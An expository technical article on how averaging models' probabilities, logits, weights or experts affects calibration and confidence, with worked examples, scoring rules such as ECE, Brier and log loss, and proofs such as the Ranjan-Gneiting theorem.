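# Averaging models and what it does to their confidence

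## Confidence, calibration and four places to average

Model averaging combines several trained models, or several versions of one model, into a single predictor. People use it mainly because the combination tends to make fewer mistakes than its parts. It also changes the predictor's confidence, which matters when software acts on a confidence score. For example, a hospital's image classifier might send doubtful scans to a radiologist, and a cheap language model might send hard questions to an expensive one. Passing on a case because of low confidence is called deferral, and it works well only if the confidence score is reliable.

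The models are neural networks that choose from a fixed set of answers, which can be image classes, the options of a multiple-choice question, or the tokens (words and pieces of words) that could come next in a text.

### From logits to confidence

For each input, the last layer of such a network produces one raw score per possible answer, its logit. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

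$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of answer $k$ and $K$ is the number of possible answers. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two possible answers, the first logit minus the second equals the log-odds of the first answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of about 4.6 gives 0.99.

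Confidence is the probability a model gives to the answer it ranks first, which is 0.665 in the example with three logits.

Language models can express confidence in several ways. They assign softmax probabilities to tokens, but they can also write out a number ("I am 80% sure"), hedge, or decline to answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns against treating these signals as interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can be trustworthy when its written percentages are not, or the other way round. Many measurements of commercial models use the written number because outsiders often can't access anything else.

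### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A model is overconfident if the probabilities it assigns to its answers are higher than the rate at which those answers are right, and underconfident if they are lower. Both are properties of many predictions taken together, so a single answer can't show that a confidence of 0.8 was wrong.

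The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the predictions into $B$ bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\right|$$

A recent experiment has numbers small enough to work by hand. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, with a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model then tried to settle the remaining 87. These probabilities are forecasts of success rather than confidence in a finished answer, but the arithmetic is the same.

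| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Share solved | Gap | Problems × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 20.03 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 10.79 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 9.32 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 3.60 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.90 |

The last column adds up to 44.64, and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. The model's confidence implied that it would settle about 54 of the problems, but it settled nine. Open conjectures are far harder than most of what people ask, so the size of this gap is a poor guide to the model's calibration on everyday questions.

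ECE has a known weakness, which is that a forecaster can score perfectly without distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. In the same data, a forecaster that stated 0.103 (nine divided by 87) for every problem would have an ECE of zero but would be useless for choosing which problem to try first. ChatGPT's own forecasts were hopeless as probabilities, but they did help with that choice. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or more (23.5%) and 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) makes the same point for classifiers in general, noting that a model that ignores its input and always states how common each class is has perfect calibration. A constant score is worthless for deferral, since any threshold defers either every case or none.

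The constant forecaster lacks sharpness, which is how far stated probabilities move away from the base rate toward 0 and 1. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a model can be very sharp and very wrong. The aim is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

Two other measures reward both qualities at once. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Log loss is the mean negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer:

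$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i(\text{true answer})$$

Lower is better for both. They are proper scoring rules, which means that stating the true probability gives the lowest score on average. For the Brier score this takes one line to check. If the answer is right with frequency $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected score is

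$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

and the first term vanishes only at $p = q$.

The two rules penalize confident mistakes very differently. On a question with two possible answers, a wrong answer given with 0.60 confidence has a Brier score of 0.36 and a log loss of 0.92. At 0.99 confidence, the penalties are 0.98 and 4.61. The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, while log loss grows without limit as confidence in the wrong answer approaches 1.

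*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits such scores into parts and gives an example that quantifies the role of sharpness. Two kinds of input are equally common, and the answer is "yes" 90% of the time for one and 10% of the time for the other. A model that always states 0.5 is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Of that, 0.09 comes from chance that no forecaster could remove, 0.16 comes from treating the two kinds of input alike, and none comes from miscalibration. Adjusting the stated number cannot remove the 0.16, because the model states the same number for both kinds of input.

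### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

A 2005 study found neural networks generally well calibrated on two-class problems. Their reputation for overconfidence dates from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compared an old design with newer ones on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network, a five-layer LeNet, had an ECE of 4.85%. A newer 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%.

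Guo and colleagues' explanation starts from log loss, which these networks minimise in training. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence in them, so training keeps increasing it. The network's confidence on new images is then too high. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on those images got worse. Greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation (the penalties that keep weights small) were each associated with worse calibration, but they do not call any of these a cause.

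The remedy they recommend is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities together, and one below 1 spreads them apart. At $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.506 instead of 0.665. The practitioner picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on examples that the network did not train on. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which one is largest, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same. Choosing $T$ this way cut the 110-layer ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

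A single temperature makes all predictions more confident or all of them less confident, so it cannot correct a network that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. With several models, the temperature can be fitted before or after averaging, and the order matters.

Developers of current language models seldom report calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families and found no calibration results in any. A measurement from September 2026 gives some idea of how well calibrated current models are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a folder of synthetic financial documents and 41 questions, ran each question three times, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol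 gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or above. Its average confidence was 98.5, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated in that top band, with an average confidence of 94.5 and 94.8% of 97 answers right. In the next band down, its average confidence was 86.2 and 65% of its answers were right, though there were only 20 of them. The question set is small, and an audit found that the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their wording (a date in an unexpected format, for instance), so part of the measured overconfidence may come from grading errors.

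Models are not always overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on the hardest tests, but most were underconfident on easy ones. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 200 private multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Calibration also depends on how a model was trained, and instruction tuning tends to damage it. An averaging method that lowers confidence therefore improves calibration when a model is overconfident but worsens it when the model is underconfident.

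### Four places to average

Each member $m$ of a set of $M$ networks has weights $\theta_m$, logits $z_m$ and probabilities $p_m$. A designer can combine the members at four places between the input and the final probability.

| Place | Formula | Computation per input | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | $p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$ | $M$ full passes | $M$ networks |
| Logits | $p = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m z_m\right)$ | $M$ full passes | $M$ networks |
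| Weights | $p = \text{softmax}\left(f\left(x;\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \theta_m\right)\right)$ | one pass | one network |
| Hidden activations | $h' = \sum_{i \in S(h)} g_i(h)\,E_i(h)$ | a few experts per layer, and the router | all the experts |

The linear pool is the mean of the models' probabilities. It is the usual way to combine the predictions of a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Wu and Gales describe it as an approximation to Bayesian prediction, which would average over every possible setting of the weights according to how plausible each setting is given the training data.

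Averaging the logits gives the logarithmic pool. The name comes from an equivalent formula in terms of probabilities. Exponentiating a mean of logits is the same as taking a geometric mean of their exponentials, so up to rescaling the result is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities:

$$p_k \propto \prod_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}^{1/M}$$

Both pools need every member to run on every input, so five members cost about five times as much as one.

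A model soup averages its members' weights position by position, which leaves only one network to store and run. The members must share one architecture, and in practice they are usually fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained network. In the table, $f(x;\theta)$ stands for the logits that a network with weights $\theta$ computes from input $x$.

The fourth place is inside a single network. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many small subnetworks, the experts $E_i$, and a router that scores them for each token. The layer runs only the set $S(h)$ of top-scoring experts and sums their outputs using the router's weights $g_i(h)$, where $h$ is the activation vector entering the layer. A layer with 64 experts that uses two per token needs roughly the computation of two experts, but all 64 must be in memory. The experts normally train together as parts of one model, so they are members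 of an ensemble only in a loose sense.

Now suppose that two models answer a yes-or-no question, both say yes, and their confidences are 0.99 and 0.60. The linear pool gives

$$\frac{0.99 + 0.60}{2} = 0.795.$$

The logarithmic pool averages the members' log-odds. Here these are 4.595 and 0.405, so their mean is 2.500, which converts back to a probability of 0.924. Both rules combine the same two members and answer yes, but a system that defers when confidence is below 0.90 would pass the case on under the first rule and keep it under the second.

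Which figure is better depends on how often the answer is right when these two models report 0.99 and 0.60. If it is right in 80% of those cases, the linear pool is nearly calibrated there and the logarithmic pool is overconfident. If it is right in 92%, the logarithmic pool is nearly calibrated and the linear pool is underconfident.

With three or more possible answers, the mean logit also depends on the probabilities the members give the other options. Suppose the first model gives 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001, and the second gives 0.60, 0.04 and 0.36. Because the two models rank different answers second, the logarithmic pool's confidence rises to 0.953, while the linear pool's stays at 0.795.

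For averaged weights no such calculation exists, because the members' outputs do not determine the result. A toy network with two weights makes this plain. Let it multiply its input by $a$ and then by $b$, so that for an input of 1 the log-odds are $ab$. The first member has $a = 1$ and $b = 4.595$, which gives 0.99. The second needs $ab = 0.405$ to give 0.60, and many pairs of weights will do:

| Second member's $a$ and $b$ | Averaged $a$ and $b$ | Confidence after averaging |
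|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.405 | 1 and 2.5 | 0.924 |
| −1 and −0.405 | 0 and 2.095 | 0.5 |
| 4.05 and 0.1 | 2.525 and 2.348 | 0.997 |

All three versions of the second member compute the same function, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. Yet the averaged network's logit is the mean of the two members' logits in one case, zero (a probability of 0.5) in another, and higher than both members' logits in the third.

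A formula for confidence is even harder to derive for routed experts. An expert in a middle layer returns a vector of activations, which has no confidence of its own, and every later layer transforms the sum of the experts' outputs before the softmax produces a probability. We can therefore prove a good deal about the two pools from the members' probabilities alone, but the evidence on confidence in soups and mixtures of experts has to come mostly from experiments.

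## What is proved about averaging probabilities

Proofs about the linear pool hold regardless of its members' architecture or training. Many come from research on weather forecasts and expert opinion, and some predate deep learning. They show that averaging tends to lower confidence, and that the right level of confidence for the pool depends on how much information its members share.

### An upper limit on confidence

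Take one input, and let $p_{m,k}$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to answer $k$. No member gives any answer a higher probability than it gives its own top-ranked answer, so for every $k$

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_j p_{m,j}.$$

The right-hand side is the members' mean confidence. The inequality holds for every answer, including the one the pool ranks first, so the pool's confidence never exceeds that mean.

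The pool's confidence equals its members' mean confidence when they all rank the same answer first, and falls below it only when they rank different answers first. The two models that said yes with confidences of 0.99 and 0.60 had a mean confidence of 0.795, which was also the pool's confidence. Had the second model said no with 0.60 confidence, its probability for yes would have been 0.40. The pool's answer would still have been yes, but its confidence would have been 0.695, while the members' mean confidence would have stayed at 0.795.

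### Calibrated members make an underconfident pool

Now average over a whole test set. Let the members have mean confidence $c$ and mean accuracy $a$, and let the pool have mean confidence $C$ and accuracy $A$. Write $d = c - C$ for the confidence lost in averaging, which cannot be negative, and $g = A - a$ for the accuracy gained. Then

$$C - A = (c - a) - d - g.$$

The left side is the pool's overconfidence, and $c - a$ is the members' average overconfidence. If the members are calibrated overall, $c - a$ is zero and the pool is underconfident by $d + g$, which is at least the accuracy gain. For example, if the members are right 75% of the time with an average confidence of 75%, and the pool is right 80% of the time, the pool's average confidence is at most 75%. Its ECE is then at least 0.05 for any choice of bins, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between overall confidence and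 overall accuracy.

Wu and Gales prove the same result starting from calibration. If the members and the pool are all calibrated overall, the pool is no more accurate than its members are on average. Being calibrated overall is a weak condition, because a model meets it if its average confidence matches its accuracy, even if it is too confident on half the inputs and not confident enough on the rest. The comparison is with the members' average accuracy, so a pool can have a positive $g$ and still be less accurate than its best member.

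Suppose that the members' average confidence is 90% but their average accuracy is 80%, while the pool's average confidence is 86% and its accuracy is 84%. Averaging has then reduced overconfidence from ten percentage points to two. If the members had disagreed more, averaging might have made the pool underconfident.

Averaging does preserve one weak form of calibration. Wu and Gales show that if each member's average probability for every class matches that class's frequency, the pool's does too. The pool's average probability for "cat" is then correct even if its probabilities for individual inputs are too close to that average.

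### Two forecasters who both say 0.8

A small example shows where the underconfidence comes from. The answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no. Two forecasters each see a signal that points to the right answer 80% of the time, and the two signals are independent given the true answer. Each forecaster reports a probability of 0.8 for the answer their signal points to, so both are perfectly calibrated.

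When both forecasters give yes a probability of 0.8, the average is 0.8. But each signal is four times as likely to point to yes when the answer is yes as when it is no. Two signals pointing to yes make the odds 16 to 1, so the correct probability is 16/17, or about 0.941. If the signals conflict, they cancel and the probability of yes is 0.5. The table also includes the case of three such forecasters.

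| Forecasters | Signals | Share of questions | Pool's confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | agree | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.941 |
| Two | conflict | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three | all agree | 0.52 | 0.8 | 0.985 |
| Three | two against one | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Over all questions, the pool of two has an average confidence of 70.4% and is right 80% of the time. It is no more accurate than one forecaster, so $g$ is zero, and the whole 9.6-point shortfall is $d$, the confidence lost on questions where the signals conflict. Adding a third forecaster raises accuracy to 89.6% but leaves average confidence at 70.4%. This makes the pool underconfident by 19.2 points, half from lost confidence and half from gained accuracy.

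If the two forecasters share one signal, the second forecast adds no information. When both give 0.8, the correct probability is 0.8, which is also their average. A system that defers cases below 0.90 would be right to defer this one, but could have kept it if the signals were independent. The stated probabilities are the same either way, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can distinguish the two situations.

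Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, derive the best way to combine forecasts when forecasters share some information and hold some privately. They explain the underconfidence as double counting. Each forecast is based partly on the base rate, so an average of two forecasts counts it twice. Shared information reduces the correction needed. In one of their models, two analysts judge whether a borrower will default. Each starts with no view and has seen two past cases. An analyst who saw two defaults gives a probability of 0.75. When both analysts give 0.75, the correct probability is 0.833 if they saw four different cases, 0.80 if they had one in common, and 0.75 if they saw the same two.

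In other models they study, the best combination is sometimes less extreme than the average, and shared information makes this more likely. They add that models trained on the same data often pick up similar features. Members of a deep ensemble usually have the same training set and always see the same input, so their signals are probably closer to shared than to independent.

Lichtendahl and colleagues measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate rather than from 0.5. Their example is Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. Suppose two forecasters with independent evidence both give a 30% chance of rain. Each has raised the odds of rain from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. Applying that factor twice gives a probability of 62%. Averaging their forecasts still gives 30%, which amounts to 70% confidence in a dry day. On such days the average is overconfident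 and usually wrong, and moving it further from 0.5 would make it worse. Averaged forecasts can therefore be underconfident overall but overconfident on particular inputs.

### A stronger bound and its assumption

Wu and Gales also derive a bound for each level of confidence separately. On the inputs where the pool's confidence is about 0.8, for example, the pool is again no more confident than its members are on average. Suppose that the pool and each member are calibrated on this group of inputs, so that the average confidence of each equals its accuracy there. Then the pool cannot be more accurate on the group than its members are on average. If they were all calibrated on every such group, the pool would gain no accuracy over its members' average at any level of confidence.

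The difficulty is the bound's assumption that all members are calibrated on the same groups of inputs, which are formed by the pool's confidence. Ordinary calibration groups inputs by each member's own confidence. In the example with two independent signals, each forecaster is right on 80% of all the questions where its confidence is 0.8. On the questions where the pool's confidence is also 0.8, the signals agree, and each forecaster is right 94.1% of the time. Both forecasters are therefore calibrated in the ordinary sense but not on the pool's group.

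Wu and Gales prove that the assumption holds if all members group the inputs identically at every probability. But such members give the same probabilities on every input, so averaging them changes nothing, and Wu and Gales call this case trivial. They acknowledge that the groups generally differ and that the stronger bound then fails. The overall result from the previous section does not depend on this assumption.

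### Entropy and disagreement

Confidence depends on one answer's probability. Entropy takes in all of them:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

It is zero when one answer has probability 1 and highest when all the answers are equally likely. Because the pool's probabilities are means of the members', its entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_{m,k}\ln \bar p_k = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{mean entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_{m,k}\ln\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

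The second step adds and subtracts $p_{m,k}\ln p_{m,k}$. The last term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much several distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all members assign the same probabilities. So the pool's entropy is at least the members' mean entropy, and the difference between the two is exactly this divergence.

Entropy reflects disagreement between members that confidence does not. If two members give yes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the pool's confidence is 0.75, equal to their mean confidence. Their mean entropy is 0.499 and the pool's is 0.562, so their disagreement, measured by the difference, is 0.063.

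Krüger (2025), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, derives the same kind of split for any proper scoring rule. Entropy then means the score a forecaster would expect if its own probabilities were true. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no question this is $p(1-p)$, and the disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m) + V, \qquad V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar p)^2.$$

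Krüger shows that the same quantity measures what the pool gains in performance. With $y$ equal to 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no,

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - y)^2 - V.$$

This holds on every question, whatever the outcome. Suppose two members give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. If the answer is yes, their mean Brier score is 0.085 and the pool's is 0.0625. If it is no, the scores are 0.585 and 0.5625. In both cases the pool's score is better by 0.0225, which is $V$. A pool can therefore have worse calibration than its members and still have a better Brier score than their average.

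### A signed miscalibration score

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, combine these two effects in one score for yes-or-no questions. They call it the Deviation from Calibration score:

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\right].$$

It is the Brier score the model gets minus the one it would expect if its probabilities were true. A model that is too sure of itself scores worse than it expects, so a positive DC indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Rewriting the score in terms of confidence makes this explicit. If $\text{conf}$ is the model's confidence and $r$ is 1 when its answer is right and 0 otherwise, then

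$$\text{DC} = \mathbb{E}\left[(2\,\text{conf} - 1)(\text{conf} - r)\right],$$

which is average overconfidence with more weight on the more confident answers.

What averaging does to DC follows directly from the two equations for the Brier score. The first term of DC falls by $V$ and the term subtracted from it rises by $V$, so DC falls by $2V$. The argument also works for unequal weights $w_i$ that are non-negative and add up to 1. Twice the weighted variance equals the weighted sum of squared differences over all pairs, which gives Rahaman and Thiery's identity:

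$$\text{DC}\left(\sum_i w_i p_i\right) = \sum_i w_i\,\text{DC}(p_i) - \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\,\mathbb{E}\left[(p_i - p_j)^2\right].$$

The two forecasters with independent signals both have scores of zero. Their probabilities for yes differ by 0.6 on 32% of questions, so the last term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.32 \times 0.36 = 0.0576$. The pool's score is therefore −0.0576.

If the members' average score is positive, a little disagreement moves the pool's score towards zero. The pool's score ends up further from zero than that average if the last term is more than twice the average. If the members are calibrated or underconfident on average, any disagreement makes the score worse. Rahaman and Thiery conclude that averaging generally benefits calibration only when each network is overconfident, and report experiments that support this. Every calibrated model has a DC of zero, but an uncalibrated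 model can too, because overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others.

### The Ranjan-Gneiting theorem

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness if at least two of them have positive weight. Unlike the bound based on accuracy, the theorem applies even if averaging doesn't improve accuracy. Rahaman and Thiery's identity gives a short proof that the average is uncalibrated. Every calibrated forecast has a DC of zero, but the average of calibrated forecasts has a negative DC if any two of them ever differ.

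The theorem had two forerunners. In 1995 Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera studied whether a rule for combining opinions is coherent, meaning that its result could be the correct probability given everything the forecasters state. An average with fixed positive weights is never coherent when the forecasters are calibrated and differ. In 2004 Hora proved a similar result for forecasts that give a whole distribution for a quantity such as temperature. Mixing two different calibrated forecasts of this kind always gives an uncalibrated one.

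*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) brought these results together with a simple argument about variances. The argument uses the probability each forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the forecasts are too wide, outcomes land near the middle too often and the variance is lower. The pool's probability is the weighted average of its members' probabilities, and the variance of a weighted average is never larger than the largest variance among its parts. When calibrated members differ, the pool's variance falls below 1/12, so the pool is too wide.

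Their simulation shows that such a pool can still outperform each forecast in it. Three calibrated forecasts, each based on different partial information, had variances of 0.081, 0.086 and 0.085 on test data. The linear pool's variance was 0.066, which is clearly too low. Yet its log loss was 1.922, compared with 1.992 for the best single forecast.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado consider the case where the true frequency of yes, given all the members' probabilities, depends only on their average. In that case, the average is calibrated exactly when it equals that frequency. The middle columns of the table show an example from their paper, in which each member's probability is 0.25 or 0.75 and all four combinations are equally common. The last two columns show the example with the numbers changed so that the members are overconfident.

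| Members | Pool (members calibrated) | True frequency | Pool (members overconfident) | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One low, one high | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both high | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first case, a member that predicts 0.75 is right half the time when the other member disagrees and always when it agrees, or 75% of the time overall. Each member is therefore calibrated, but their average is not. In the second case, the average is perfectly calibrated even though a member that predicts 0.9 is right only 70% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem shows that calibrated members can meet the condition only if they are identical, so calibrating each member before averaging does not ensure that the average is calibrated.

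### Two repairs

The theorem implies that any correction should come after averaging. Ranjan and Gneiting propose the beta-transformed pool, which passes the weighted average through a curve:

$$p = B_{\alpha,\beta}\left(\sum_m w_m p_m\right).$$

Here $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it leaves probabilities unchanged. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, values above 1 push probabilities away from 0.5 and values below 1 pull them towards it. Unequal values move that dividing point, which helps when the base rate is far from 0.5.

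With $\alpha = \beta = 3$ the curve is $10x^3 - 15x^4 + 6x^5$. It turns 0.8 into 0.942 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it almost exactly corrects the pool of two forecasters with independent signals. With three such forecasters, the same curve turns 0.6 into 0.683, which is too low, as is 0.942 for 0.8. If the forecasters share a signal, the right curve is the straight line, which leaves the pool unchanged. The parameters therefore have to be estimated from past cases with known outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan choose them, along with the weights, to minimise log loss. In their simulation this raised the pool's variance from 0.066 to 0.084 and lowered its log loss from 1.922 to 1.886.

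Gneiting and Ranjan also prove that, for continuous forecasts on the same range, some choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ always gives a pool of the right width. Changing the weights of a linear pool cannot do this, because if every member is too wide, so is every weighted average of them.

*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes a repair called exterior trimming, which drops the lowest and highest forecasts and averages the rest. Suppose five economists give inflation forecasts centred on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%, each with a variance of 1. The pool's variance is the average variance plus the variance of the centres, or 1 + 2 = 3. Dropping the two outer forecasts reduces it to 1.67. The paper's tests on the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters show that trimmed pools can outperform the linear pool.

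Trimming the highest and lowest probabilities doesn't help when all the forecasters give the same probability. If three forecasters with independent signals all say 0.8, trimming leaves 0.8, but the correct figure is 0.985. If they split two against one, trimming raises the average from 0.6 to 0.8, which is correct. Overall, trimming halves the pool's underconfidence, from 19.2 points to 9.6.

### When overconfidence survives averaging

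Averaging reduces overconfidence only when the models disagree. If two models always give the same answer with 95% confidence and are right 70% of the time, their pool does the same, and adding ten more copies changes nothing. Even when the models disagree, the pool can still be overconfident. If the members average 95% confidence and 70% accuracy, a pool with 92% confidence and 74% accuracy is overconfident by 18 points.

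For pools of overconfident forecasters who are not very diverse, *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* suggests interior trimming, which drops the moderate forecasts and keeps the outer ones. With the five economists, keeping only the forecasts centred on 1% and 5% raises the pool's variance from 3 to 5. Interior trimming can't help if all the forecasts are identical, but the beta-transformed pool can. Values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ below 1 can lower 0.95 to 0.70 if past outcomes show that 0.70 is right.

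Even when the members are diverse, averaging does not correct their average miscalibration on inputs where they all rank the same answer first. On those inputs, the pool's confidence is the members' mean confidence and its accuracy is the same as theirs. In the example with independent signals, the pool was underconfident because each forecaster gave a probability of 0.8 but was right 94.1% of the time when they agreed. If the members tend to make the same mistakes, their accuracy when they agree can be lower than their confidence, which makes the pool overconfident on those inputs.

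## What is proved about averaging logits

The linear pool can never be more confident than its members are on average. Averaging logits instead produces a logarithmic pool, which has no such limit. The logarithmic pool is usually more confident than the linear pool, but a single member can shift it a long way in either direction. Neither pool accounts for whether the members relied on the same evidence.

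### From mean logits to a geometric mean

Averaging logits, as noted earlier, gives the geometric mean of the members' probabilities up to rescaling. With the rescaling included, the pool's probability for answer $k$ is

$$q_k = \frac{G_k}{Z}, \qquad G_k = \prod_m p_{m,k}^{1/M}, \qquad Z = \sum_j G_j.$$

Here $G_k$ is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for answer $k$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the results sum to 1. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so $Z$ is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if all members give the same probabilities. For the two models with confidences of 0.99 and 0.60 in yes, the geometric means are 0.771 for yes and 0.063 for no. Their sum $Z$ is 0.834, and 0.771/0.834 gives the 0.924 found earlier from the log-odds.

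A model soup approximates this pool when its members' weights are close enough that the logits change almost linearly between them.

### A gain in log loss that is the same for every answer

If $y$ is the true answer, taking the negative logarithm of $q_y$ gives the pool's log loss:

$$-\ln q_y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(-\ln p_{m,y}\right) + \ln Z.$$

Since $\ln Z$ is never positive, the pool's loss is below its members' mean loss by $-\ln Z$. That quantity sums over all the answers and does not involve $y$, so the gain is the same whichever answer is right. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, show that it measures disagreement. It equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the pool and its members:

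$$-\ln Z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_{m,k}}.$$

This term plays the same role for log loss and the logarithmic pool as the variance $V$ does for the Brier score and the linear pool. Both can be computed without knowing any true answers.

The linear pool's log loss is also no higher than the mean of its members' losses, but the reduction, $\ln(\bar p_y / G_y)$, depends on the true answer. The table gives the losses for the models at 0.99 and 0.60.

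| True answer | Members' mean log loss | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.260 | 0.229 | 0.079 |
| No | 2.761 | 1.585 | 2.579 |

The logarithmic pool gains 0.182 in both rows. The linear pool gains 0.031 if the answer is yes and 1.176 if it is no. The linear pool has the lower average loss if yes is right in fewer than about 87% of such cases, and the logarithmic pool does otherwise.

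Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, match each proper scoring rule with the pool that has the largest guaranteed gain under it. For log loss, this is the logarithmic pool, because any other set of probabilities must also add up to 1 and so must give at least one answer less than $q$ does. If that answer is true, the gain is smaller than $-\ln Z$. The guarantee is only about the worst case, so the logarithmic pool may not be better on average.

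*Ensembling over Classifiers* (Gupta, Smith and colleagues, 2022) splits a single network's expected log loss into a bias and a variance. The bias is the loss of a central prediction, found by averaging the logits of every possible training run. The variance measures how much the runs scatter around that prediction. The paper proves that averaging logits across ensemble members reduces the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging probabilities also reduces the variance, but it can raise or lower the bias.

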